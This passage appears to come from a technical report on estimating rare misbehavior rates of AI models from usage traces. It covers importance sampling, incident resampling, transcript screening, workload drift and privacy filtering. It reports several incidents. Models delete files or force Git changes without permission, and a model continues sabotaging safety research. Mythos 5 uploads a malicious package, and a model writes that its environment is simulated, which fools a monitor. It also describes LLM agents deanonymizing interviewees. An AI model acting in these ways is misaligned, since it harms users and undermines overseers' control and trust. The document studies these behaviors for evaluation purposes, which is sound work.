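where *h* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If a failure is 1,000 times as likely under *Q* as under *P*, the evaluator sees it 1,000 times as often and counts each sighting as a thousandth. The estimate is right on average as long as *Q* can produce every failure that *P* can. It is unreliable when *Q* almost never produces some of them, for the same reason that a quiet failure upset the estimate above.

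Several recent methods build on this or related ideas. ALE, published by Reichherzer and colleagues in October 2026, estimates how often a fine-tuned model still shows a failure that the fine-tuning was meant to suppress. It uses the difference *d* between the log-probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models assign to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers sample from a family of models defined by

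log *p*<sub>α</sub> = log *p*<sub>original</sub> + α*d* − log *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and setting it to 0 gives the original. Larger values reverse the fine-tuning further, until failures become common. To choose α, the researchers measure how far the outputs have moved from the original model's, which requires no grading.

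In the example of the secret values, 124 of 1,024 runs failed at α = 4.5. The token probabilities of those failures also show how quickly the failure rate changes with α, so the researchers can extend the trend back to the fine-tuned model at α = −1. For instance, if the rate fell by a factor of 5.5 each time α decreased by 1, it would drop from 12 percent to about 1 in 100,000. The estimate could be wrong if the trend bends between those two points, but direct measurements of 41 rates suggest that it usually doesn't bend much, since 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three. About 1,000 graded runs were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 100,000. The method needs the full token probabilities of both models, so outsiders can use it only on models whose weights are public.

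*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and responses and reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. To estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes at least 6,000 tokens, RareTrap first finds the length that only a tenth of responses exceed, which was 492 tokens. It then generates variations of the prompts behind those long responses, finds the length that a tenth of the new responses exceed, and so on. After three such thresholds, 23.3 percent of responses reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. This works because a response can be partway to 6,000 tokens. The method would be harder to apply to a failure such as deleting a database, unless someone found a way to measure how close the model had come to deleting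 it.

Eshra and colleagues used artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary. Switching to a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, so they describe their results as controlled reference measures and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

Kim and colleagues found that failures on grade-school math problems cluster on a few inputs. In one template about juggling balls, 82 percent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers learned which values tend to cause failures, sampled those more often, and used importance weights to correct for the oversampling. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. The distribution *P* is artificial here too, because it treats every combination of names and numbers as equally likely.

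Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the question fixed and study how a model's answers vary. They change the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version and reweight the samples to correct for the change. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct measurement. Their direct measurements show why a single answer per question can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful questions when asked once, but after 10,000 attempts per question it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent.

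In the earlier paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how likely rare outputs are over a distribution of inputs. According to Eshra and colleagues, such work typically restricts the event to specific features of the output, so it is hard to apply to behavior that appears only in a whole response.

These methods estimate *m* in the risk formula, either in a chosen situation or averaged over artificial inputs, so *w* must still come from a trace. The trace should also supply the exact wording of requests, because Angell and colleagues found that harmless rephrasings of a question can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator who tests one tidy version of a request may therefore get a precise estimate that is wrong for nearly everyone who makes that request.

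### Starting from known incidents

Evaluators can also see more failures by starting from sessions in which a model has already failed. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test built from its employees' sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. In each session, a model had taken a destructive action without explicit permission, such as deleting files, killing jobs or forcing changes in Git. Anthropic cut each transcript just before that action, had Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 each generate one next action, and used a language model to judge whether the new action was destructive.

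Both models behaved destructively less than half the time, even though a model had done so at the same point in the real session. Mythos Preview behaved destructively less often than Opus 4.6 regardless of which model's sessions Anthropic used, but the size of the difference depended strongly on that choice.

These rates are conditional. They show how often a model acts destructively given that it is at a point where a model once did, and such points are a tiny and unusual part of all sessions. A situation *x* appears among the old model's incidents in proportion to *w*(*x*) · *m*<sub>old</sub>(*x*), so the candidate's expected rate in the test is

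*c* = Σ *w*(*x*) · *m*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) · *m*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) / Σ *w*(*x*) · *m*<sub>old</sub>(*x*).

Situations in which the old model never failed drop out entirely. An invented example with three situations shows how misleading this can be.

| | Share of turns | Old model fails | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous cleanup request | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 10% |
| Routine Git command | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
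| Job that has stopped responding | 1 in 1,000 | never | 5% |
| Failures per 100,000 turns | | 6 | 8 |
| Failure rate when resampled from the old model's incidents | | 42% | 8% |

The candidate looks five times safer in the test but fails a third more often in use. If the evaluator uses the candidate's incidents instead, the old model's failure rate is 6.3 percent and the candidate's is 4.4 percent, so the candidate still looks better, but by much less. Anthropic's results have the same pattern. They don't show that Mythos Preview was more destructive in ordinary use, but the test alone cannot rule that out. A developer would also need to know how often each model got into such situations by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5 reports that this model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

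Outside testers of Mythos Preview raised the same issue about another experiment, in which they gave models transcripts of an AI agent that had already begun to sabotage safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 12 percent of cases and a later one in 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6. When the testers gave Mythos Preview research tasks without such a beginning, it never sabotaged any. They caution that the first result is not a direct proxy for deployment, because a model would have to start the sabotage itself to get into that situation. The first result does show whether a model would notice and correct sabotage already under way.

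Where the transcript is cut also matters. Anthropic took the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, and resampled the model near its harmful actions. When the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, the model stopped 90 percent of the time. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped 40 percent of the time. A cut just before the harmful action thus keeps the earlier turns that make the action more likely, while an earlier cut gives the candidate a chance to take another path.

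Resampling can also show that a good outcome was lucky. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. When Anthropic resampled that transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the new versions. An evaluator who looked only for completed attacks would have discarded this session, even though it was just as informative as a completed attack.

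### Screening 481 million transcripts

Resampling from incidents requires finding them first. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations for cases in which Claude had reached the internet by mistake, and reported three incidents. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

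The transcripts Anthropic scanned included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts) and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic does not list customers' conversations among them. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

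The four incidents comprised seven runs, so if each run is one transcript, a random sample of a million from the 481 million transcripts would have had only about a 1.4 percent chance of including any of them. Screening works because the first stage takes little enough compute to run on every transcript. However, seven in 481 million does not estimate the rate of misbehavior in deployment, because all seven runs took place in evaluations that one outside company had built, where the models had been told to hack a target and had internet access through a configuration error.

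The scan's detection of all four known incidents is also limited evidence that it missed nothing. A scan that detects only 47 percent of incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time, and these four had a lot in common. The second stage may miss incidents because a model's own reasoning can mislead the model that reviews it. A different monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1 percent of the actions, apparently because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

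Anthropic could have checked the first stage by reviewing a random sample of the 472 million transcripts it did not flag. But even if a sample of 30,000 contained no incident, the rule of three would only limit the share with an incident to 1 in 10,000, so Anthropic could still have missed up to about 47,000 incidents. The absence of web addresses is much stronger evidence that those transcripts involved no internet access than a sample of that size could provide.

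## Drift between recording and deployment

Even a carefully sampled trace records how people used an earlier model in an earlier month. By the time the candidate model is in use, people may ask for different things, and the software around the model may have changed. In the risk formula, this drift can change *w*, the share of turns in which a situation arises, or *m*, the probability that the model misbehaves in that situation.

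### Four kinds of drift

Users may change what they ask. The journalist Robert Hart reports that 73 percent of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Tasks also move between products. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the ten most common tasks on the Claude.ai chat site fell from 24 to 19 percent of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because coding work moved to the interface that Claude Code uses. A trace of the chat site alone would wrongly suggest that people wanted less help with code.

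The tools and permissions around the model may change even if users type the same words. If someone asks for more disk space, a model that can only suggest commands leaves the decision to the user, but a model that can run them may delete something important. New features can also change how people work. Anthropic found that between August and November 2025, the share of Claude.ai conversations in which people worked through a task with the model rose by five percentage points to 52 percent, while the share in which they handed the task over fell by four points to 45 percent. Anthropic had added features such as file creation in the same period. Delegation had been growing until then, so a developer who extrapolated the trend would have wrongly predicted further growth.

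Seasons and events cause temporary drift. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) puts personal use at around 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent on weekends. If traffic were equal every day, a trace recorded only on weekdays would understate personal use by about a tenth, which is a small error. But on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A trace from February could miss most of the harm done by a model that gives bad tax advice.

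Temporary drift of this kind often returns, so last April's trace may be a better guide to next April than last month's. Feitelson describes a simple model for workloads with a cycle:

*X<sub>i</sub>* = *C*<sub>*i* mod *T*</sub> + *Z<sub>i</sub>*,

where *X<sub>i</sub>* is the quantity measured at time *i*, *T* is the length of the cycle, *C* is its repeating shape and *Z* is random variation. For a weekly cycle, averaging all the Mondays, all the Tuesdays and so on gives *C*. A few months of data are enough for this, but a yearly cycle needs several years of comparable records, which few AI products have.

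Finally, the new model itself may cause drift because people trust it with more. After an agent has fixed small bugs correctly for a month, its user may hand over a whole database migration and stop reading each command. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) estimated how long requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who had submitted at least one task estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and give it more freedom as they gain experience. These figures don't show how much of the change is due to trust, because the products also improved and attracted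 new users.

Traces recorded before release cannot contain this last kind of drift. A developer could measure it by releasing the model gradually and choosing at random who gets it first. Users with and without the new model would experience the same season and events, so a difference in what they ask would be due to the model. But users take time to trust a model, and OpenAI's measurement window for GPT-5.4 closed three weeks after release, so the forecast errors would not have reflected any later change in what people delegated to it.

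### A file system traced twice

Computer systems researchers have measured drift by returning to the same kind of site years later. In *A Trace-Driven Analysis of the UNIX 4.2 BSD File System*, Ousterhout, Da Costa and colleagues (1985) recorded how people used files on three shared computers at the University of California, Berkeley, for two to three days each, to learn how much network capacity and cache memory a shared file system would need. Using simulations, they predicted that a four-megabyte cache would eliminate 65 to 90 percent of disk accesses for file data, depending on how soon the system wrote new data to disk.

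Designers of network file systems relied on these results for six years. In 1991, Baker, Hartman and colleagues repeated the analysis at Berkeley in *Measurements of a Distributed File System*. The mix of users was similar, but they now had about 40 personal workstations, each roughly ten times as fast as one of the old shared machines.

| | 1985 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Data per active user, averaged over ten minutes | 0.4 kilobytes per second | 8 kilobytes per second |
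| Data per active user, averaged over ten seconds | 1.5 kilobytes per second | 47 kilobytes per second |
| Read-only accesses that read a whole file in order | about 70% | 78% |
| Time within which users closed 75% of files | half a second | a quarter of a second |
| Reads that the cache could not answer | 10% (predicted, 4-megabyte cache) | 41% (measured, caches averaging 7 megabytes) |

The caches missed about four times as often as the 1985 study had predicted, despite being larger. Baker and colleagues suspect that very large files were the reason, since the largest files had grown more than tenfold. A large file read once from start to finish can fill a cache with data that nobody needs again. On machines that processed such files, up to 97 percent of reads missed the cache.

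Several design conclusions from 1985 still held in 1991. People still read most files in order, and 65 to 80 percent of new files still disappeared within 30 seconds. Caches were still useful, supplying about 60 percent of the data that programs read. They had also become more necessary, because one user's programs moved more than 9.6 megabytes per second for ten seconds, about ten times what the network could carry. The conclusions about quantities held up less well. In 1985, Ousterhout and colleagues estimated that a 10-megabit-per-second network could support many hundreds of users. At the average rate in 1991, about 150 active users without caches would have used all its capacity.

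The second study also shows how much a workload can vary within one period. On two of the eight days that Baker and colleagues traced, two users ran class projects with very large files. Programs read about 13,000 and 18,000 megabytes on those days, compared with 800 to 2,300 on the other six. Anyone who traced only those two days would have greatly overstated the growth since 1985.

### Google's clusters in 2011 and 2019

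Google runs its computing jobs on large clusters, called cells, under a scheduler named Borg. It published a month-long trace of one cell from May 2011, which several hundred researchers used. It later released a trace of eight cells from May 2019, explaining that machines, software and workloads had all changed since 2011.

Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020), in *Borg*, compared the two traces and found that the median number of jobs arriving per hour had risen 3.7-fold, from 885 to 3,309 per cell, although the cells contained about as many machines as before. Much of the work had also moved from the free tier, which has the lowest priority, to a tier for batch jobs that can wait in a queue. Batch jobs now used about 20 percent of a cell's capacity, while the share used by high-priority production jobs had stayed roughly constant.

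A scheduler that keeps small jobs from waiting behind the few enormous ones was a good idea in 2011, and the case for it was stronger in 2019. The largest 1 percent of jobs accounted for 97.3 percent of processor time in 2011 and 99.2 percent in 2019. Other features of 2011 did not last. For example, Borg promises jobs more capacity than a cell has, assuming that most will not use all they request. It did this more aggressively with processors than with memory in 2011, but treated the two about equally by 2019.

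A change in what a trace records can look like a change in the workload. Many researchers had reported surprisingly high failure rates in the 2011 Borg trace. When a Borg job ends, the system automatically kills any jobs that depend on it, but the 2011 trace did not record which jobs depended on which, so routine cleanup could look like failure. The 2019 trace includes this information, and in it 87 percent of jobs with a parent were killed, compared with 41 percent of the others. Tirmazi and colleagues suspect that the missing information misled the earlier studies.

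The eight cells in the 2019 trace also differed from one another. The typical machine was almost 30 percentage points busier in the busiest cell than in the least busy one. The 2011 trace covers only one cell, so part of any difference between the two years may be due to which cell Google chose.

At both sites, the conclusions that lasted were about the shape of the workload, such as that a few jobs account for nearly all the work. Many of the amounts changed severalfold, and one rose about thirtyfold. This suggests that a misbehavior rate, which is also an amount, will be hard to forecast from an old trace.

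### Correcting for a changed mix

A change in what users ask can raise the overall misbehavior rate without any change in the model. Suppose a model fails on 10 of every 100,000 chat turns and on 200 of every 100,000 agent turns. If 90 percent of turns are chat, the overall rate per 100,000 is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29.

If chat then falls to 60 percent of turns, the rate becomes

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 200 = 86.

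The rate has almost tripled, though the model is just as reliable as before at each kind of work. A developer who compared the two totals might conclude that the model had got worse.

If the developer can predict the new mix, reweighting repairs the forecast. Let *W<sub>h</sub>* be the share of group *h* in the trace, *V<sub>h</sub>* its expected share after release, and *r<sub>h</sub>* the candidate's misbehavior rate on that group. The corrected forecast is

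*r* = Σ *V<sub>h</sub>* · *r<sub>h</sub>*,

which is the same as counting each recorded turn *V<sub>h</sub>*/*W<sub>h</sub>* times. Here a chat turn counts two thirds of a time and an agent turn four times. In a sample of 100,000 turns with the old mix, the evaluator expects 9 chat failures and 20 agent failures. After weighting, they count as 6 and 80, which gives the correct total of 86.

The corrected forecast is less precise because almost all of it depends on 20 failures. Its typical chance error is about 18 in either direction, compared with 9 for a forecast from a new sample of the same size drawn from the new mix. An evaluator who expects the shift can avoid most of this loss of precision by sampling agent turns more heavily from the start.

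The new mix is itself a forecast. In this example, each additional percentage point of agent work adds 1.9 failures per 100,000 turns, so an agent share between 30 and 50 percent would give a rate between 67 and 105. Usage studies show that the share is changing quickly. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who were not software developers. According to Virtualization Review's *Codex study points to work's agentic AI future with some surprises* (2026), Codex produced 16.5 percent of individual users' combined Codex and ChatGPT output on June 11, and 63.3 percent of organizations' output.

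Those are shares of tokens, but the formula uses shares of turns. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* gives a similar figure of 64 percent for business customers and says agents generate more output because they do longer tasks. If an agent turn produces 20 times as many tokens as a chat turn, 64 percent of the tokens is only about 8 percent of the turns. In the example above, a developer who used the token share as the turn share would forecast 132 failures per 100,000 turns instead of about 26.

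Reweighting also assumes that the work inside each group stays the same. Anthropic rated on a five-point scale how much its model decided by itself, and found an average difference of 0.37 points between Claude Code and its other products for chat and office work. Only about a third of the difference arose because people used Claude Code to produce different things. The rest arose because they delegated more when producing the same things. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the other products but a single prompt in Claude Code. If users moved from one product to the other, an evaluator who corrected only for the mix of outputs would therefore miss most of the change in autonomy. (Anthropic measured autonomy and not failures, so the effect on a misbehavior rate could be larger or smaller.)

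Reweighting cannot correct for a task type that is absent from the trace, like the shopping agent's payments in the earlier example, because there are no turns to reweight. Suppose the new product lets agents work unattended overnight, which the old one did not, and these turns soon make up 5 percent of the total. If the agent fails on 200 of every 100,000 overnight turns, they add 10 failures per 100,000 turns to the overall rate. If it fails on 2,000, they add 100, more than all other turns combined. The old trace contains no evidence about which failure rate is more likely.

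A task type that is merely rare causes a milder version of the problem. If a sample of 100,000 turns contains ten of a type that will grow to 5 percent of traffic, each of the ten has to count 500 times. One failure among them would add 500 failures per 100,000 turns to the forecast, and if none failed, the type would add nothing to it.

### Which weeks to sample

A developer can also limit drift by using the most recent traffic. Williams and colleagues instead sampled from long periods, which offer broader coverage and depend less on the season. For the GPT-5.4 forecast, they used conversations with GPT-5.2 from December 11, 2025, to January 31, 2026. These conversations were about 6 to 13 weeks old when the measurement window opened on March 12, and they included Christmas and New Year, when people may well use a chatbot differently.

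The researchers later checked how much misbehavior rates varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the median category, rates varied more within one deployment than between one deployment and the next. The categories that varied most changed more between deployments, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

Williams and colleagues note that the comparison is confounded because OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation) and made other adjustments while the models were in use. This is drift in the model's surroundings, and using newer conversations would correct it only if users' messages had also changed. It would be better to simulate the candidate with the system prompt it will have after release.

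Chance probably explains some of the weekly variation too. The study's sample for GPT-5.2 contains about 200,000 conversations from a little over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a misbehavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear fewer than three times in an average week, and its measured rate could easily double or halve even if the true rate stayed the same.

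The results, taken at face value, suggest that recent conversations would have given better forecasts, and Williams and colleagues cautiously draw this conclusion. The possible gain is limited because prefix mismatch accounted for a factor of at most about 2.5 in any GPT-5.4 forecast.

An evaluator with little data has to balance drift against sampling error, because including older traces reduces sampling error but makes the estimate less current. Suppose each week's recording contains 100,000 turns, and a misbehavior that has been rising by 5 percent a week now occurs 20 times per 100,000 turns.

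| Weeks in the sample | Typical error due to chance | Error due to drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | none |
| 4 | 12% | 7% too low |
| 10 | 8% | 19% too low |

Four weeks is the best of these choices. One week contains too few failures, and ten weeks include too much of the past.

A large developer can mostly avoid the trade-off because it records far more conversations than it can grade. It can take its whole sample from the last week or two, using complete weeks so that weekends get their proper share. The chosen week might be unusual, however, as the week of the tax deadline would be. Grading a small sample from each of several earlier weeks would reveal this, and the spread between those weeks would give a more realistic margin of error than one based on chance alone.

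### WildChat as a substitute for recent traffic

Outside researchers usually have no recent traffic to sample and must use whatever is public. WildChat, for example, is a collection of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published, so it contains only volunteers' conversations.

Williams and colleagues used WildChat to test how well a trace two or three years old can forecast the behavior of current models. They simulated the deployments of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations for each. The forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9 percent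 of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

This loss is surprisingly small for such an old trace. Sheahan and Carroll report that about 67 percent of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and that in 3 percent the user only said hello. People may have asked chatbots for hateful or sexual content in much the same way in 2023 as they do now, which would explain why old requests are still useful for forecasting such failures.

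Sheahan and Carroll repeated the analysis with two more models, o3 and GPT-5, and 19 categories of misbehavior. They found that 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Evaluations using WildChat also ranked models from several developers in nearly the same order as Petri, an auditing tool that uses synthetic conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll consider six categories most relevant to agents: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. The forecast errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which WildChat predicted well, was an exception. The real rates in this test came from ChatGPT, where agent work is much less common than in Codex, so WildChat would probably be an even poorer guide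 to a coding agent's behavior.

The figure of 37 seems to conflict with the average error of 3.6 that Sheahan and Carroll give for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A multiplicative error is never less than 1, so if the arithmetic mean for the six were at least 37, the mean for all eight would be at least 28. The two figures must be different kinds of average. The larger one probably reflects a few very large errors, which can occur when a misbehavior is very rare in the WildChat simulation but fairly common in deployment.

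The blog post by Sheahan and Carroll and the paper by Williams and colleagues also give different errors for the misalignment categories. In the paper, the average error was 2.5 when the grader could read the model's reasoning and 3.1 when it could not, as outside researchers usually cannot. In the blog post, the figures were 3.6 and 4.0. Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to the additional models they included. In both analyses, hiding the reasoning made the forecasts only somewhat worse on average, and in the paper the difference was not statistically significant. For concealed uncertainty, however, Sheahan and Carroll report that the error roughly tripled, which makes sense because a grader needs the model's private reasoning to notice that its answer sounded too sure.

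The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of age. WildChat differs from recent traffic in its date, its users and the website they used, and any of these could have made the forecasts worse. An outside researcher could correct for some of the differences by reweighting WildChat's topics to match a recent usage study. Reweighting would not help much with agent work, because WildChat contains hardly any long sessions with tools to weight more heavily.

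## Privacy filtering and missing users

Like WildChat, a developer's own trace leaves out some people's conversations. Privacy filtering may drop whole users or sessions, and it may redact the remaining sessions by deleting or replacing names, passwords and other details. In the risk formula, dropping users distorts *w*, because the situations those users brought to the model are rarer in the trace than in deployment. Redaction changes the situation *x*, so the evaluator measures *m* for a request that differs from the one the user made. The two effects need separate treatment, because even perfect redaction doesn't correct for missing users.

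### Hiding addresses in network traces

Network researchers have long faced the same problem with recordings of internet traffic. Each packet of data has a header with the addresses of its sender and recipient. An address is usually a 32-bit number, and machines on the same network share its first bits, called the prefix. Replacing every address with a random one hides the machines but destroys the shared prefixes. Routers use prefixes to decide where to send packets, so the recording becomes useless for studying routing.

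Xu, Fan and colleagues (2002), in *Prefix-Preserving IP Address Anonymization*, solved this with a scheme now known as Crypto-PAn. If two real addresses agree in exactly their first *k* bits, so do their replacements. The scheme goes through an address from left to right and keeps or flips each bit:

*a*′<sub>*i*</sub> = *a*<sub>*i*</sub> ⊕ *f*(*a*<sub>1</sub> … *a*<sub>*i*−1</sub>).

Here *f* is 0 or 1, depending on a secret key and the bits before position *i*, and ⊕ means the bit flips when *f* is 1. Two addresses that start with the same bits therefore get the same flips up to and including the first bit where they differ.

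This property also helps an attacker, however strong the key. Suppose the attacker has learned the real address behind one replacement, and a second replacement has exactly its first 24 bits in common with that replacement. The two real addresses must then share their first 24 bits and differ in the 25th, which leaves 128 possibilities for the second address out of about four billion. An attacker can learn the first address by sending recognizable packets into the network during the recording and looking for them in the published trace. Xu and colleagues found that the damage from such attacks varies between traces, so the owner has to judge each release separately.

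In *The Devil and Packet Trace Anonymization* (2006), Pang, Allman and colleagues describe how they prepared traces from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for publication. They removed the packets' contents and replaced the addresses. They also replaced the timestamps that some packets carry with simple counters, because timestamps can reveal that a computer's clock runs slightly fast or slow, which can identify the computer. Nobody could then use the traces to develop security software that inspects packet contents, or use the timestamps to work out how long a machine had been running.

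To check what else anonymization had removed, the researchers ran two analysis tools on both the original and the anonymized traces. One counts the packets and bytes in each connection, and its results were identical apart from the addresses. The other could still recognize machines' operating systems but could no longer estimate how long the machines had been running. Whether the anonymized traces were representative therefore depended on the question being studied.

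Security scanners often probe a network's addresses in numerical order, so anyone who recognized a scan in the trace could work out the real addresses. Pang and colleagues therefore gave each machine a different replacement address in scanning traffic than in other traffic, which made it impossible to study all of a scanned machine's traffic together. They also deleted the traffic of an internal security program. In total they removed about 0.01 percent of packets, but they warn that missing traffic can lead to wrong conclusions, such as that a congested network was not congested. They recommend publishing at least the number of deleted packets.

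Even careful anonymization may fail later. *Playing Devil's Advocate*, by Scott Coull and co-authors, shows how to use only public information to identify machines in anonymized traces from several networks.

### What Google hid in its cluster trace

Google's 2011 cluster trace contained little personal information, but it could have revealed business secrets. *Obfuscatory obscanturism* (Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein, 2012) explains how Google prepared the trace for release. Google released data from only one cluster to hide the size of its fleet. It replaced each job or user name with the same code throughout, and divided processor and memory figures by the capacity of the largest machine, so that the largest value was 1.

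The codes let researchers follow a job that ran repeatedly, but not learn its purpose. A researcher who found a daily pattern could not tell whether it came from the public's habits or from an automatic job specific to Google. Reiss and colleagues also warn that obfuscation can easily remove clues about dependencies between jobs. Tirmazi and colleagues later suspected that missing information of this kind had misled researchers about how often jobs failed.

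The rescaling did not hide much. Many tasks use exactly one processor core, which creates a spike in a chart of processor use, and anyone who recognizes it can convert every figure back to real units. The spike was still visible after rounding to the nearest fifth of a core. The researchers knew that rescaling processor use would probably not work, but released the trace anyway. Outside events can also reveal a hidden name. For example, someone could learn which coded jobs belonged to Gmail by matching a burst of failed tasks to the date of a publicized Gmail outage.

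### Filtering too little

Conversations reveal far more about users than job records do, and the best-known example of the risk involves search logs. In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches that some 650,000 people had made over three months. It replaced each person's user name with a single number but left the searches unedited, so anyone could read all of one person's searches together. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon traced one number to a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, who had searched for services in her town and for people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file within days, but copies had already spread.

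The reporters had to do this by hand, but AI agents can now do it cheaply. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had an agent try to identify 33 of the scientists interviewed, and judged that it named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly. They estimated that running the agent cost $1 to $4 per person.

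Nobody outside Anthropic can be certain who gave those interviews, so *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) generated 822 artificial ones from public information about real people. It tested ways of hiding the speakers' identities on 143 of these interviews, using 12 combinations of models and settings as attackers.

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average share of speakers identified |
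|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names and similar items masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Phrases that a trained model considers risky removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking names is the usual practice, but at least one attacker still identified 85.3 percent of the speakers. People can be identified from ordinary phrases, such as a description of their job together with a project and its dates. Using plausible false details protected speakers best on average, although some models discounted the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

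These percentages overstate the risk for a typical chat because the researchers chose interviews that at least one attacker had already solved, and the speakers were based on people who had described themselves publicly online. Among Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li found 43 matches (3.4 percent) that held up after several rounds of checking. But even if only one conversation in 1,000 identified its user, publishing a million conversations would expose about 1,000 people.

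### Who is missing from the ChatGPT study

OpenAI did not publish the conversations in its deployment simulation study, but it still filtered them heavily. The table lists most of what Williams and colleagues excluded. The right-hand column is informed guesswork because the study gives no misbehavior rates for the excluded ChatGPT traffic.

| Left out | Failures that the omission may hide |
|---|---|
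| People who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve models | Bad advice about illness, legal trouble or confidential work |
| Temporary chats | Harmful answers on subjects that people keep out of their history, such as sex or self-harm |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Invented figures in business documents, leaks of company secrets |
| API traffic, from other companies' software | Errors in automated systems where nobody reads each response, large-scale misuse |
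| Codex | Destructive commands, unauthorized use of passwords |
| Conversations with attached files | Invented file contents, obedience to instructions hidden in a file |

The study also left out OpenAI's employees, which may have made the trace more representative of the public, because staff are likely to spend more time testing the models. The researchers excluded attachments because their software could not yet process them, so better engineering could restore that part of the traffic. (They studied employees' use of Codex separately, in the tool simulations described earlier.)

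Omissions that depend on a user's choice are harder to correct. If people opted out at random, the remaining users would represent them well. If the choice depended only on the topic, the evaluator could give more weight to the remaining conversations on sensitive topics. But when two people ask about the same symptom, the one who uses a temporary chat may tell the model more, and reweighting by topic would not correct for that difference.

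The accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts is little evidence of how well they account for the missing traffic, because the researchers applied the same filtering to the conversations they used to check the forecasts. A forecast could be exactly right for the remaining users but far too low for all users, including those filtered out.

Changes in privacy settings can also look like changes in a model. Suppose a model fails 10 times per 100,000 turns in the 70 percent of traffic that a developer may use, and 50 times per 100,000 in the hidden 30 percent. If a new default setting makes half of the hidden traffic available, the measured rate rises from 10 to about 17 per 100,000, even though neither the model nor its users have changed. Williams and colleagues list privacy updates among the reasons recorded conversations may differ from those in the deployment they are meant to simulate.

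### A bound on what is missing

An evaluator who can't see the missing traffic can at least calculate how much it might matter. Let *q* be the missing share of turns, *r*<sub>seen</sub> the misbehavior rate in the rest and *r*<sub>missing</sub> the unknown rate in the missing part. The overall rate is

*r* = (1 − *q*) · *r*<sub>seen</sub> + *q* · *r*<sub>missing</sub>.

With 30 percent missing and 10 failures per 100,000 turns in the rest, this gives

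*r* = 7 + 0.3 · *r*<sub>missing</sub>.

The overall failure rate would be 7 per 100,000 if none of the missing turns failed and 30,007 per 100,000 if all of them did, so the data don't provide a useful upper limit.

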